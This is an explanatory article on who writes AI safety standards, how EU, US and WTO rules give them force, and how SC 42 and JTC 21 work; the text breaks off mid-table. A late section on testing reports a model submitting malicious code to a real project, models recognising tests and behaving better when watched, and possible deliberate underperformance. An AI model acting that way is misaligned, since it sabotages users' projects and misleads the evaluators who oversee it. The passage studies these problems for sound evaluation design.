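# Who writes AI safety standards, and what trade law lets states require

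## How a voluntary standard becomes a legal duty, and what trade law adds

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out rules or guidelines for repeated use. Standards cover things like the dimensions of shipping containers and the strength of the seams on stuffed toys, and they are voluntary unless a law makes them binding. In the past few years governments have begun to place duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which legislators often identify by the amount of computation used to train them. Legislators tend to set a goal and leave the detail to others, often a standards body, where company experts and national delegations do much of the drafting. A state that finds the result too weak, or too slow in coming, can write its own rules, but world trade law limits the rules and tests it may impose on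 foreign products.

Article 55 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to do large-scale damage to health, safety, security or fundamental rights. Their developers must evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office (the European Commission's supervisor for AI), and protect both the model and the hardware behind it from attack. A duty to evaluate, reduce or report risks of severe harm is a frontier safety obligation.

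Article 55 lists no protocols, so a developer can't know whether it has complied until somebody decides which abilities to test for, how hard the testers should try, how many successes in how many attempts count as dangerous, and what records an inspector may ask to see. *Standard Setting*, part of artificialintelligenceact.eu's online guide to the Act, says the legislators expected technical experts to settle these questions in standards and to revise the standards as the state of the art moved.

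American states have left a similar gap. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Those thresholds measure outcomes, so a developer still has to work out what score on which test should hold back a release.

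### A toy and a model

A standard is most useful when it specifies the hazard, the test procedure and a numerical limit, as ASTM F963, the toy standard from the American standards organisation ASTM International, does for magnets. Strong magnets are dangerous to small children who swallow them, because two magnets can attract each other through the wall of the gut. According to a summary by the CPSC, the US consumer product safety regulator, a laboratory first subjects the toy to "use-and-abuse" testing. If a magnet comes loose and fits inside a cylinder of set size, its flux index (a measure of magnetic strength) must be below 50.

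Toymakers could ignore the ASTM F963 safety standard for years, until Congress made it mandatory for children's toys in 2008. Its limit on magnets then became a condition of sale. The standard is now what trade lawyers call a technical regulation, meaning a document that sets out product characteristics or related production methods and that producers must follow.

Conformity assessment is any procedure, such as testing, inspection or certification, for determining whether something meets the requirements of a rule. A state can impose a rule without requiring a test. For example, makers and importers of products for children of twelve or under need CPSC certificates based on tests by an outside laboratory. A toy for thirteen-year-olds may fall under the same standard, but its maker needs neither the laboratory test nor the certificate.

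A standards body could write a standard for a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as substantially helping a cyberattack. The standard would specify the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the score above which the model counts as dangerous. If a legislature then banned the sale of models that score above that threshold, the standard would become the content of a technical regulation, at least if a model counts as a "product" in trade law, which is far from obvious. Running the evaluation on a model would be conformity assessment.

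Many of the procedures this requires already exist. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, two members of Germany's national accreditation body, matches each component of an AI system to an existing international procedure. For the model itself, the paper lists inspection, laboratory testing and validation, which here means checking a provider's statements about qualities such as reliability. The assessor can be the developer, a customer, or an independent body whose competence an accreditation body has confirmed, but only the independent body may issue a certificate.

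The assessors have no equivalent of the flux index. Kuch and Kirmes point out that nobody has agreed what quantity to measure in order to call a model "robust", or where the threshold should lie. They add that a developer's in-house tests are not a substitute, because an outside assessor needs methods that give comparable results across many different models. Since the behaviour of neural networks is hard to predict, they expect certifiers to work indirectly, by auditing how the organisation manages its AI and monitoring the system in use. They even call certificates for such management systems the only "trust anchor" available. As accreditors, they have a professional interest in certificates, and they were writing about AI systems of every kind, not frontier models in particular. But if they are right, an auditor can truthfully certify that a frontier developer has orderly procedures for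 managing risk, and the developer can still release a model that helps people break into power stations.

### Four routes to legal force

**Citation in law.** Congress took the most direct route with the toy standard, ASTM F963, by naming it in a statute. US federal regulations identify the version the regulator has accepted, and a toy must meet the version in force on the day it is manufactured. The regulations leave out clauses that repeat existing federal rules, so only part of the standard is mandatory. Anyone can read the mandatory text for free in ASTM's online reading room, but some of the other standards it refers to may be available only for a fee.

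A statute can also cite standards much more loosely. California's *SB 53*, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists alignment with national and international standards among the things the framework must document, and Brookings says more strongly that frameworks must "show alignment" with them. The legislature's own summary uses milder wording, under which the developer describes how it "approaches" incorporating national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. A developer that followed few standards and explained why might well comply. No particular standard becomes binding this way, although a developer that has published a commitment to one will find it harder to drop quietly.

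**Presumption of conformity.** The EU AI Act follows the pattern of European product law. According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, the Act sets the essential requirements and technical standards supply concrete ways of meeting them. The Commission formally asks the European standards organisations to draft a standard, checks the draft against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law is called a harmonised standard. Under Article 40 of the Act, anyone who follows a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is legally assumed to comply with the Act's requirements, but this presumption of conformity extends only to the requirements the standard covers.

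According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities, who must show that a product that meets the standard still breaks the law. A company may legally ignore the standard and rely on its own reading of the Act, but then it must prove compliance itself. Under Article 55, a frontier developer that follows neither a harmonised standard nor an approved code of practice has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Company lawyers therefore have good reason to advise following the standard, which gives the people who draft it more power than the word "voluntary" suggests.

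That power has not yet been used for frontier models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission did request standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as safety components of products, but those are running late. In the meantime, developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice. The Commission presents the code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

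Buyers can make a standard binding through procurement contracts. If a ministry or a bank accepts bids only from suppliers with a certain certificate, every firm that wants the business must get one, even without a new law. Kuch and Kirmes say that a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, can serve as evidence in tenders and in dealings between businesses. But a developer with plenty of other customers can decline to bid, and a purchasing condition doesn't affect a model that the developer runs only internally.

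**Evidence in court.** When somebody sues for negligence, the court has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and both sides may cite industry standards. Departing from a well-known standard looks careless, while following it helps the defence but does not guarantee success. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radio to receive the weather forecast, even though hardly any tug operators supplied radios at the time. The court reasoned that an entire industry can lag behind what prudence demands. Frontier developers who agree among themselves on a lax standard likewise risk being held liable even if they follow it. As a way of enforcing safety duties, however, negligence suits have an obvious weakness when the harm is a catastrophe, because the court rules only after it has happened.

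### The bodies that write the documents

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, one per member country, and covers almost every field of industry. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same work for electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency, so governments represent its member states, but companies can join its technical work. The IEEE is a professional association of engineers, and people and firms take part in its standards work directly rather than through a national delegation.

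CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and a third organisation, ETSI, handles telecommunications. In June 2021 CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, which drafts the harmonised standards for the AI Act. Agreements between the European and international bodies allow CEN to adopt an ISO standard whole, and the Commission says it prefers to build on international standards where they fit.

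National standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom, cast their country's vote at ISO and choose its experts. Many of them are private associations with no minister in charge. The newer AI safety and security institutes are government bodies. One of them, the UK AI Security Institute, tests frontier models and publishes research on how to test them. These institutes have much of the technical knowledge a good standard would need, but they have no vote of their own at ISO and, as a rule, cannot issue binding rules.

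### What trade law adds

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has 166 members, and its Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) has governed technical regulations, standards and conformity assessment for products since 1995. It is meant to let states protect safety, health and other public goals while preventing product rules that shut out foreign competitors, whether deliberately or through carelessness. A state must not treat foreign products worse than its own, treat one country's products worse than another's, or restrict trade more than its goal requires. Where a relevant international standard exists, the state must use it as a basis for its own rules, with some exceptions. Lawyers have disagreed over what makes a standard "international". The state must also notify other members of its plans while there is still time to change them.

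The duty to start from international standards matters most to standards writers, because it means a voluntary standard can constrain governments. If ISO and IEC publish a standard for evaluating frontier models and a state finds it too weak, the state may still go further, but it may have to explain to its trading partners why the international standard was not enough. The European Commission has already made such a judgement about ISO/IEC 42001. It concluded that the standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires, and it asked CEN and CENELEC for a new standard.

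*Trade Rules for Industry 4.0*, a 2021 book chapter on the TBT Agreement and new technology, explains that the duty to notify begins once a state has decided to regulate, well before it has a finished law. The chapter counts 3,337 notifications in 2019, up from 3,000 the year before. Other members can comment on a draft or raise a specific trade concern, an objection voiced in a WTO committee without starting a legal dispute. Some of the notified measures covered 3D printers and drones, where governments worried less about defective machines than about misuse of working ones, such as printing a weapon. Governments have the same worry about a frontier AI model that could help with a cyberattack. 3D printers and drones are plainly goods, but a model that customers reach over the internet may be a service, and services fall under a different WTO treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services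 (GATS).

The WTO secretariat wants governments to coordinate their AI rules. Its report *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) warns of regulatory fragmentation, in which each country sets its own rules and small firms in particular struggle to satisfy them all. For example, a company may have to pay for the same test in twenty countries. Accreditation is meant to reduce this repetition by giving one country grounds to trust another's laboratories. *Trading with Intelligence* also simulates trade growth to 2040 and finds a gain of almost 14 percentage points in an optimistic scenario and just under 7 in a cautious one. Because the scenarios differ in how widely countries adopt AI and how much productivity rises, the gap between them does not measure the cost of differing safety rules, such as a strict national test.

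### Who takes part, to whom they answer, and how long it takes

A committee, regulator or company that fills in the detail of a frontier safety obligation makes choices that a legislature declined to make. Whether it should be trusted with them depends a good deal on who takes part. Experts can join JTC 21 only by applying through their national standards body, and the work takes time that a large company can pay for more easily than a charity or a small country can. A government without staff to send can also be shut out. To offset this, the EU funds participation, and one fellowship programme for experts in digital standards has paid out over €7 million to more than 900 people. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) is also meant to draw in a wider range of participants. Still, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about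 EU institutions, opened an inquiry after the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the Commission over the transparency and inclusiveness of AI standard-setting. The complaint doesn't prove fault, but it suggests that the group sees the drafting as more than a technicality.

Voters can remove legislators who pass a bad safety law, but not the members of a standards committee, who answer to the employers and national bodies that sent them. In the European system, the Commission supplies some of the missing control. Its officials observe JTC 21 meetings without drafting, and it can refuse to cite a standard that falls short of the Act. The strength of that check depends on whether the Commission can realistically refuse when it has no other text to use.

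Finally, standards can take years to update. The 2017 edition of the American toy standard applied to toys made from the end of February 2018, and its successor took over in April 2024. A six-year gap is tolerable for magnets, because their physics doesn't change. But frontier developers replace their leading models within months, and a test that separated dangerous models from harmless ones last year may no longer do so. The quickest way to write a standard is to leave it to the few people who already run the tests, but most of them work for the developers. A state that writes the test itself instead of waiting still has to notify other WTO members of its draft and give them time to comment.

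## The international AI committee: which countries sit, vote and lead

A government that wants to adopt an international test for dangerous models instead of writing its own is in practice waiting for SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC. By September 2025 the committee had published 40 documents and was working on 61 more, according to the *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025). These documents cover vocabulary, data quality, bias, explainability, environmental impact and many other topics, but none of the published ones sets out a dangerous-capability evaluation.

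ISO and IEC created SC 42 in 2017, and it first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private body that represents the United States at ISO, runs the secretariat, which circulates drafts, organises ballots and records decisions. Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired the committee since it began, and ISO lists him as chair until the end of 2027. ISO's rules require the chair and the secretariat to act neutrally. But national bodies pay for secretariats themselves, so rich ones tend to get the job.

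### How a proposal becomes a standard

Each participating country has one vote, so Malta's counts as much as India's. Observing members receive the documents and can comment on them, but they cannot vote on which projects the committee takes on. National bodies send experts to the working groups, where the experts speak for themselves and nobody counts votes. A convenor runs the discussion and looks for consensus, while a project editor writes the drafts and deals with the comments. ISO pays neither of them, and their employers usually cover their salaries and air fares.

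ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, went through every stage. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). In April 2020 it approved a justification study, which ISO requires before work starts on any management-system standard, and in October 2020 it approved the project plan.

A project normally has to win a ballot before drafting begins. SC 42 gives its members twelve weeks to vote. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must be in favour, and at least five must promise to send experts. The working group then writes its drafts and sends a committee draft to the national bodies for comment, which takes another two to four months. The main ballot, on the draft international standard, follows and also lasts twelve weeks. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve the draft, and no more than a quarter of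 all votes cast may be against it, not counting abstentions. If the comments lead to technical changes, a final draft goes out for eight more weeks under the same thresholds, and members can only accept or reject it. ISO/IEC 42001 appeared in December 2023, a little over four years after the advisory group began.

The quarter rule lets a minority block a draft. SC 42 had 49 participating members in September 2025. If all of them voted and nobody else did, thirteen negative votes would defeat a draft. The European national bodies could cast that many on their own. The developing countries on the committee probably could too, if they agreed and all voted.

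ISO also publishes technical specifications for subjects that are still developing. A technical specification needs approval from only two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote. Unlike a full standard, it does not go to a wider ballot, where a quarter of the votes could block it. SC 42 publishes much of its work on testing this way.

The lighter route has still taken years. AI Standards Hub's *Information technology* (2024), a database entry, lists a proposal called "Testing for AI Systems" at the pre-draft stage in January 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal almost certainly became the technical specification ISO/IEC 42119-2, a general overview of AI testing, because the two have identically worded scopes. The final draft came out in May 2025, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) gives the publication date as 2 November 2025,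 three years and ten months after the pre-draft stage.

Part 3 of the series, on verification and validation, has taken longer still. ISO/IEC (2022) registered the project in November 2022, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is numbered as the second version of the final draft.

Delays like these are routine. ISO lets a committee choose a timetable of up to 36 months and then ask for nine more. *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024) records that, at one meeting in October 2024, the committee moved three projects to the 36-month timetable and gave two others, including Part 3, the nine-month extension. The United Kingdom objected to two of the five delays and Japan to one.

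### What ISO/IEC 42001 asks for

ISO/IEC 42001 is the SC 42 document that companies are most likely to have encountered, because outside auditors can certify them against it. To be certified, an organisation must write an AI policy, make named people responsible for it, assess the risks of its AI systems and decide how to treat those risks. It must also assess how the systems could affect individuals and society, audit its own compliance, report the results to senior management and correct what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as the origin of data, development records and dealings with suppliers. The organisation can leave out a control if it gives a reason.

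SC 42 has since published two companion standards. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, gives guidance on assessing the impacts of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, sets requirements for auditors.

All of this could help a frontier developer, and some of it is tedious work that firms skip when nobody checks. But the organisation itself decides how much risk to accept. The standard doesn't specify any task the model must fail at, or any score that should stop a release.

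### Members, attenders and drafters

SC 42 had 49 participating and 26 observing members in September 2025, up from the 31 and 16 that ISO listed in December 2020. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) gives ISO's total membership as 170 national standards bodies, so more than half of them don't belong to SC 42. The committee reports that a third of its members are developing countries, whereas most of the world's countries are developing.

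Europe is heavily represented among the voters. An earlier list, from when SC 42 had about forty participating members, included nineteen from the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway and Switzerland. Africa had five (the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda and Zimbabwe) and Latin America had one, Ecuador. About two-thirds of the listed countries were high-income. Brazil was not listed but was taking part in decisions by October 2024.

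Not all member countries attend SC 42's plenaries. The committee has more than 800 experts across its groups, and about 250 attend the twice-yearly plenary, half of them online. IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from two Singaporean government agencies, gave the expected attendance at the April 2026 plenary in Singapore as "more than 35 national bodies", about half of the membership.

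The parent committee, JTC 1, which covers all of information technology, has much the same gap. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) reports 47 national bodies in the committee's work, but ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) lists only 26 for its plenary in São Paulo in May 2026. The only African countries among the 26 were Nigeria and South Africa, and the only Latin American ones were Peru and the host, Brazil.

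Working groups draft most of the text, so who convenes the groups and edits the drafts matters more than who attends plenaries. The table counts the convenors listed in SC 42's business plan and the editors the committee reappointed in October 2024. Some people hold more than one post.

| Where the post-holder's national body is | Convenor posts, September 2025 | Editor posts, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
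| Europe | 8 | 11 |
| Japan, South Korea and Australia | 3 | 8 |
| United States and Canada | 2 | 4 |
| China | 1 | 2 |
| India | 0 | 2 |
| Africa | 1 | 0 |
| Latin America | 0 | 0 |
| Rest of Asia | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 15 | 27 |

Developing countries make up a third of the members but hold two of the 15 convenor posts and four of the 27 editor posts. China and India hold five of those six posts. The sixth is held by a South African who co-convenes the group on natural language processing. ISO's language committee, SC 42's partner in that group, supplied him.

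These figures sort people by the national body that nominated them, which can mislead. Marta Janczarski, who convenes the working group on foundational standards, which is responsible for ISO/IEC 42001, counts as Irish. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) thank her among their advisers as a national standards officer at Microsoft. This isn't improper, since convenors must act neutrally and someone has to pay them, but it means an American company can employ the person in an Irish seat. SC 42's business plan doesn't break down the 800 experts by employer, so it can't be used to work out how common this is. Better figures exist for the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act.

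Outside organisations can take part as liaisons, which may read drafts, comment and send experts but may not vote. ISO lists 26 liaisons with the fullest access, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the WTO and MLCommons, an industry group that makes AI benchmarks. No AI safety institute is on the list, so institute staff who want to influence a draft have to go through their national body or work with a liaison.

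### China and the October 2024 proposals

China has only modest influence on the committee, despite wider concern about its influence over technical standards. It hosted the founding meeting, has convened the working group on computational methods since the group's early days, and holds two editor posts. Japan and the United Kingdom each have two convenors and four editors. The United States has two convenors, two editors, the chair and the secretariat.

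The October 2024 resolutions show some disagreement over new work. The committee agreed to put six proposals to a ballot, each naming an editor from Asia: three from India and one each from China, South Korea and Japan. All but the Japanese proposal drew objections, all from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or Germany. The Chinese proposal, for a framework to describe machine-learning models, had two objectors and seven abstainers.

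The resolutions give no reasons for the objections, so they don't show that a Western bloc was resisting Asian proposals. The objectors may have thought the drafts were thin or too close to existing work, and South Korea is hardly a rival of the United Kingdom. All six proposals went forward. Brazil abstained on every one, as a national body might if it had a vote but too few specialists to form a view.

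Chinese researchers have been more ambitious about frontier safety outside SC 42. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for dangerous-capability evaluations before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, with a writing group drawn from Chinese institutions. The closest item in SC 42's plans is a "potential AGI [artificial general intelligence] related topic", which the Chinese-convened group has tentatively scheduled for five or more years from now.

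### What keeps poorer countries out, and what has been tried

Taking part in SC 42 requires staff time as well as money for flights. The committee has five working groups and six active joint groups with other committees. Each of its 61 projects produces drafts to read, comments to write and several ballots. ISO can demote a participating member that persistently fails to vote or take part. SC 42 has surveyed its members about "call fatigue". Attending online reduces travel costs, but a national body with two or three people for all of information technology still can't follow eleven groups.

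A country also needs people who understand the subject. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI and found most of them weaker on technical safety and evaluation than on institutions. If nobody in a delegate's country has tested a large model, the delegate has little basis for judging a draft on red teaming (adversarial testing). ISO also charges for the published documents, including 159 Swiss francs for the overview of AI testing, whose final draft ran to 34 pages. Buying many such documents is a greater expense for a small regulator than for Microsoft, relative to their budgets.

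CEN-CENELEC's *Closing the Digital Standards Gap* cites the World Bank's World Development Report 2025, which found that low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented across digital standards. These countries often adopt rules that others wrote, with little chance to adapt them to local markets or to what their institutions can manage.

Standards bodies have responded with declarations and training. In the Seoul Statement of December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU made four commitments: to address social as well as technical questions in standards, to understand better how standards affect human rights, to build a more inclusive community, and to work with companies on training. ISO's description of the commitments includes no targets, deadlines or budget. The Global Network Initiative, which campaigns on human rights in technology, welcomed the statement as "an important first step" and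 asked for support to help more people take part in standards bodies (GNI, 2025).

Around the April 2026 plenary, the first in Southeast Asia, Singapore ran a training workshop with ANSI for members of ASEAN, the regional association, and hosted an ISO workshop for standards bodies and policymakers from fifteen countries. CEN-CENELEC names five further schemes, including InDiCo-Global and INSTAR, but gives no results. Two of the five, SESEC and SESEI, post European standards experts to China and India, so they spread European practice as well as know-how.

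SC 42's membership has grown substantially since 2020, and the committee credits its outreach with a 15% rise in the year to September 2025. But its leadership has barely changed. Developing countries had two convenors in November 2024, one from China and one from South Africa, and the same two a year later. In between, the committee set up a joint group on financial systems, and its two convenor posts went to Ireland and the United States. The training may need longer to have an effect, since it takes years to earn other experts' trust to lead a draft.

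### Singapore's testing standard

ISO/IEC 42119-8 is the SC 42 project closest to a standard for testing frontier models. Singapore, which proposed it, says it is the first international standard of its kind for testing generative AI. It covers benchmarking, in which testers give a system a fixed set of tasks and score the answers, and red teaming, in which they improvise prompts to try to make the system misbehave.

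BSI, the British national body, published the proposal for comment as *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8 Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*. It argues that current testing methods are fragmented and that developers want more consistent ones. The document would define terms, explain when each method is useful and where it falls short, and set requirements for planning tests and for interpreting and reporting the results. If it worked, a customer could compare two vendors' safety tests and know that they had measured roughly the same thing.

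The proposal would not cover most dangerous-capability evaluations. Its scope is systems that take text and return text, and the risks it lists are false statements, toxic language, misinformation, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It also mentions "potential for misuse", so a tester could ask a chatbot for help with a weapon and stay within scope. But to find out whether a model can substantially help a cyberattack, testers usually give it tools and a simulated network and let it work for hours. The proposal doesn't explain how to run that kind of test. It also leaves out attacks that don't work through prompts, such as poisoning the training data.

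The document also wouldn't set any numbers. According to BSI's text, it would be a "qualitative, objective-driven specification" that doesn't fix, for example, the minimum number of prompts. A developer who tried fifty prompts and one who tried fifty thousand might both be able to say they had followed it, if they explained their choice. A regulator who wanted to stop the release of a dangerous model would still have to choose the threshold.

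In June 2026 ISO's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* listed the project as newly registered, at the start of the drafting phase, with a first draft from a working group. It is planned as a technical specification, not a full international standard. If SC 42 takes the 36 months it often allows, the document will come out in about 2029. Trade law determines whether a state would then have to base its own rules on it.

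### Are the tests ready to be standardised?

AI tests can become outdated long before a committee finishes its work. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released *ARC-AGI-3*, a reasoning test made up of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. People could solve all of them, but the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard setup, according to two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz. Those gains took eight months, while the overview of AI testing took 46 months and contains no test items. If SC 42 had started writing a standard around these puzzles in March, they would have been nearly useless before the first full draft went to a vote. ARC-AGI-3 measures reasoning, not danger, but a test of hacking skill could become outdated in the same way.

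The usual reply, and a good one, is that a standard should set the testing procedure, which doesn't go out of date when a new model arrives, and leave the test items to a body that can update them faster. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the same test when OpenAI's models ran in a setup adapted for them, so the setup alone changed its score by almost 30 points. A standard could require testers to report which version of the model they used, what tools it had, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it got and how much computing each attempt used. It could also require them to keep some tasks secret and to repeat the test after any major update.

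ISO already has a way to update part of a standard without a new ballot on the whole. Its country code standard sets the rules for codes, and a maintenance agency updates the list when a country changes its name. An AI safety institute could maintain a list of test tasks in the same way. However, the members would have to trust that institute, and deciding that a model is dangerous is much more contentious than assigning a country code.

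Procedures also become outdated, though more slowly. A specification for systems that turn text into text already looks narrow now that developers sell agents that browse the web and write and run code. SC 42's testing group has planned a document on models that keep learning after release, but in September 2025 it put that work at least five years away.

A harder problem is that some models can tell when they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute encountered this after a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. The attack rate alone can't show whether the newer models are better behaved or only behave better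 when they think they are being watched. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, also reports more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In capability tests, the worry is that a model that recognises the test could deliberately do badly.

A toy magnet has the same strength in the laboratory as in the nursery, so a standard for magnets can rest on a single measurement. A frontier model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. A standard could usefully require testers to look for signs of recognition and report them, but there is no agreed way yet to correct a score for it. SC 42 could do a good job of standardising the record-keeping side of evaluation now, but a pass mark isn't ready to be standardised. Two laboratories could follow the same procedure exactly, get the same reassuring number, and both be wrong about what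 the model will do once it is released.

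## The European committee that writes standards for the AI Act

JTC 21, the European counterpart of SC 42, writes its most important standards at the European Commission's request. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards that would turn the AI Act's general requirements into instructions a company could follow, and JTC 21 took on the work. If the Commission accepts the standards, any company that follows them will have the presumption of conformity.

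The order covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, score borrowers or control machinery. It doesn't extend to frontier models, and the Commission has left general-purpose models to a code of practice. Still, JTC 21 is the fullest trial so far of using a standards committee to fill in the details of a binding AI law. Anyone who tries to do the same with frontier safety obligations can expect similar arguments over who takes part, and probably similar delays.

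### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

A standardisation request is a formal decision in which the Commission lists the standards it wants, the legal requirements they must support and a deadline. The 2023 request asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. It came more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts started work while the law's wording could still change. In 2025 the Commission replaced it with a request that follows the final text. The new request ties the presumption of conformity to high-risk systems and to Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which run from risk management to cybersecurity. It also covers the provider's quality management system and the procedure for assessing conformity.

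JTC 21 drafts standards in five working groups. Its participants come from more than twenty countries, according to a slide presentation by its secretariat, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). An editor proposes text and answers the experts' comments, and an expert who dislikes an answer can ask the group to reconsider it. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out. They explain the law and warn the experts when a draft is likely to be rejected, but they cannot vote.

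When a group has finished a draft, the national standards bodies open it to a public enquiry. Anyone may comment through their national body, and the national bodies vote. The draft passes if enough national bodies support it and those bodies represent enough of the population. The group then revises the text, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on whether to adopt it. CEN and CENELEC can then publish the standard, but following it doesn't yet give anyone the presumption of conformity.

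A standard gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act only once the Commission has assessed it and cited it in the Official Journal. Under the checklist the Commission has agreed with CEN and CENELEC, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible, and the text should cover the product's design and properties rather than the company's competence or resources. A dangerous-capability evaluation would have trouble meeting these criteria, because its result depends on how hard the testers try and on whether the model detects that it is being tested. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

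A draft standard can fail the national vote, as the quality-management standard, EN 18286, did. According to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, and the draft missed both the national-body and population thresholds. It had attracted 1,288 comments. The editor proposed an answer to each, and the group set aside five days in London in March for requests to reconsider. The standard was published by July.

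### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

JTC 21 could have avoided much of this trouble by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems. CEN and CENELEC routinely adopt international standards. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites figures from the end of 2023 showing that CEN had adopted 35% of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC had adopted 81% of its standards directly from IEC. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and ISO/IEC 42001 looked like a ready-made one. An expert who sat on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it.

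The Commission concluded that it was unsuitable, mainly because of how it defined "risk". ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, and covers harms to health, safety and fundamental rights. For example, a firm that sells software for screening job applicants might face two risks in ISO's sense: the software could wrongly reject disabled applicants, and a delay could lose the firm a big customer. A manager may trade one against the other. Only the first is a risk under the Act. The expert on both committees said that nobody in SC 42 had challenged the ISO definition until it came up in JTC 21 as a matter of law. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reported that the Commission was putting the Act's definition into the amended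 request.

The Commission also found that the two kinds of management system serve different purposes. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time of the investigation, said that ISO/IEC 42001 deals with an organisation and its processes, whereas the Act deals with products.

JTC 21 settled the dispute by starting a new standard and going through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping the parts that fitted. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the dispute delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected large companies of stalling to keep the work at the international level, but it presents no evidence of intent beyond their suspicion. CEN and CENELEC have meanwhile put ISO/IEC 42001 itself to an enquiry, in order to adopt it as a European standard without legal effect under the Act. European customers may therefore meet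 two similar-looking standards, only one of which is meant to help a supplier show that it complies with the Act.

JTC 21 still drew on SC 42's work after rejecting one document. In late 2024, more than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly or very highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Corporate Europe Observatory identified the editors of seven of those ISO/IEC texts, six of whom worked for companies. It also reports that Marta Janczarski of Microsoft, who edited ISO/IEC 42001 in SC 42, was JTC 21's editor on the same subject. An editor with that background knows the international text well, which helps when a committee is short of time, but anyone who wants to depart from that text has to persuade the person who edited it.

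### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, and in their code of conduct they tell experts not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public profiles for people who said they took part, or whom others named as participants. It found 143, including 54 from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

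JTC 21 surveyed its participants in spring 2025. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission says the survey shows that more than half of the experts come from civil society organisations, public authorities or academia, or are independent.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
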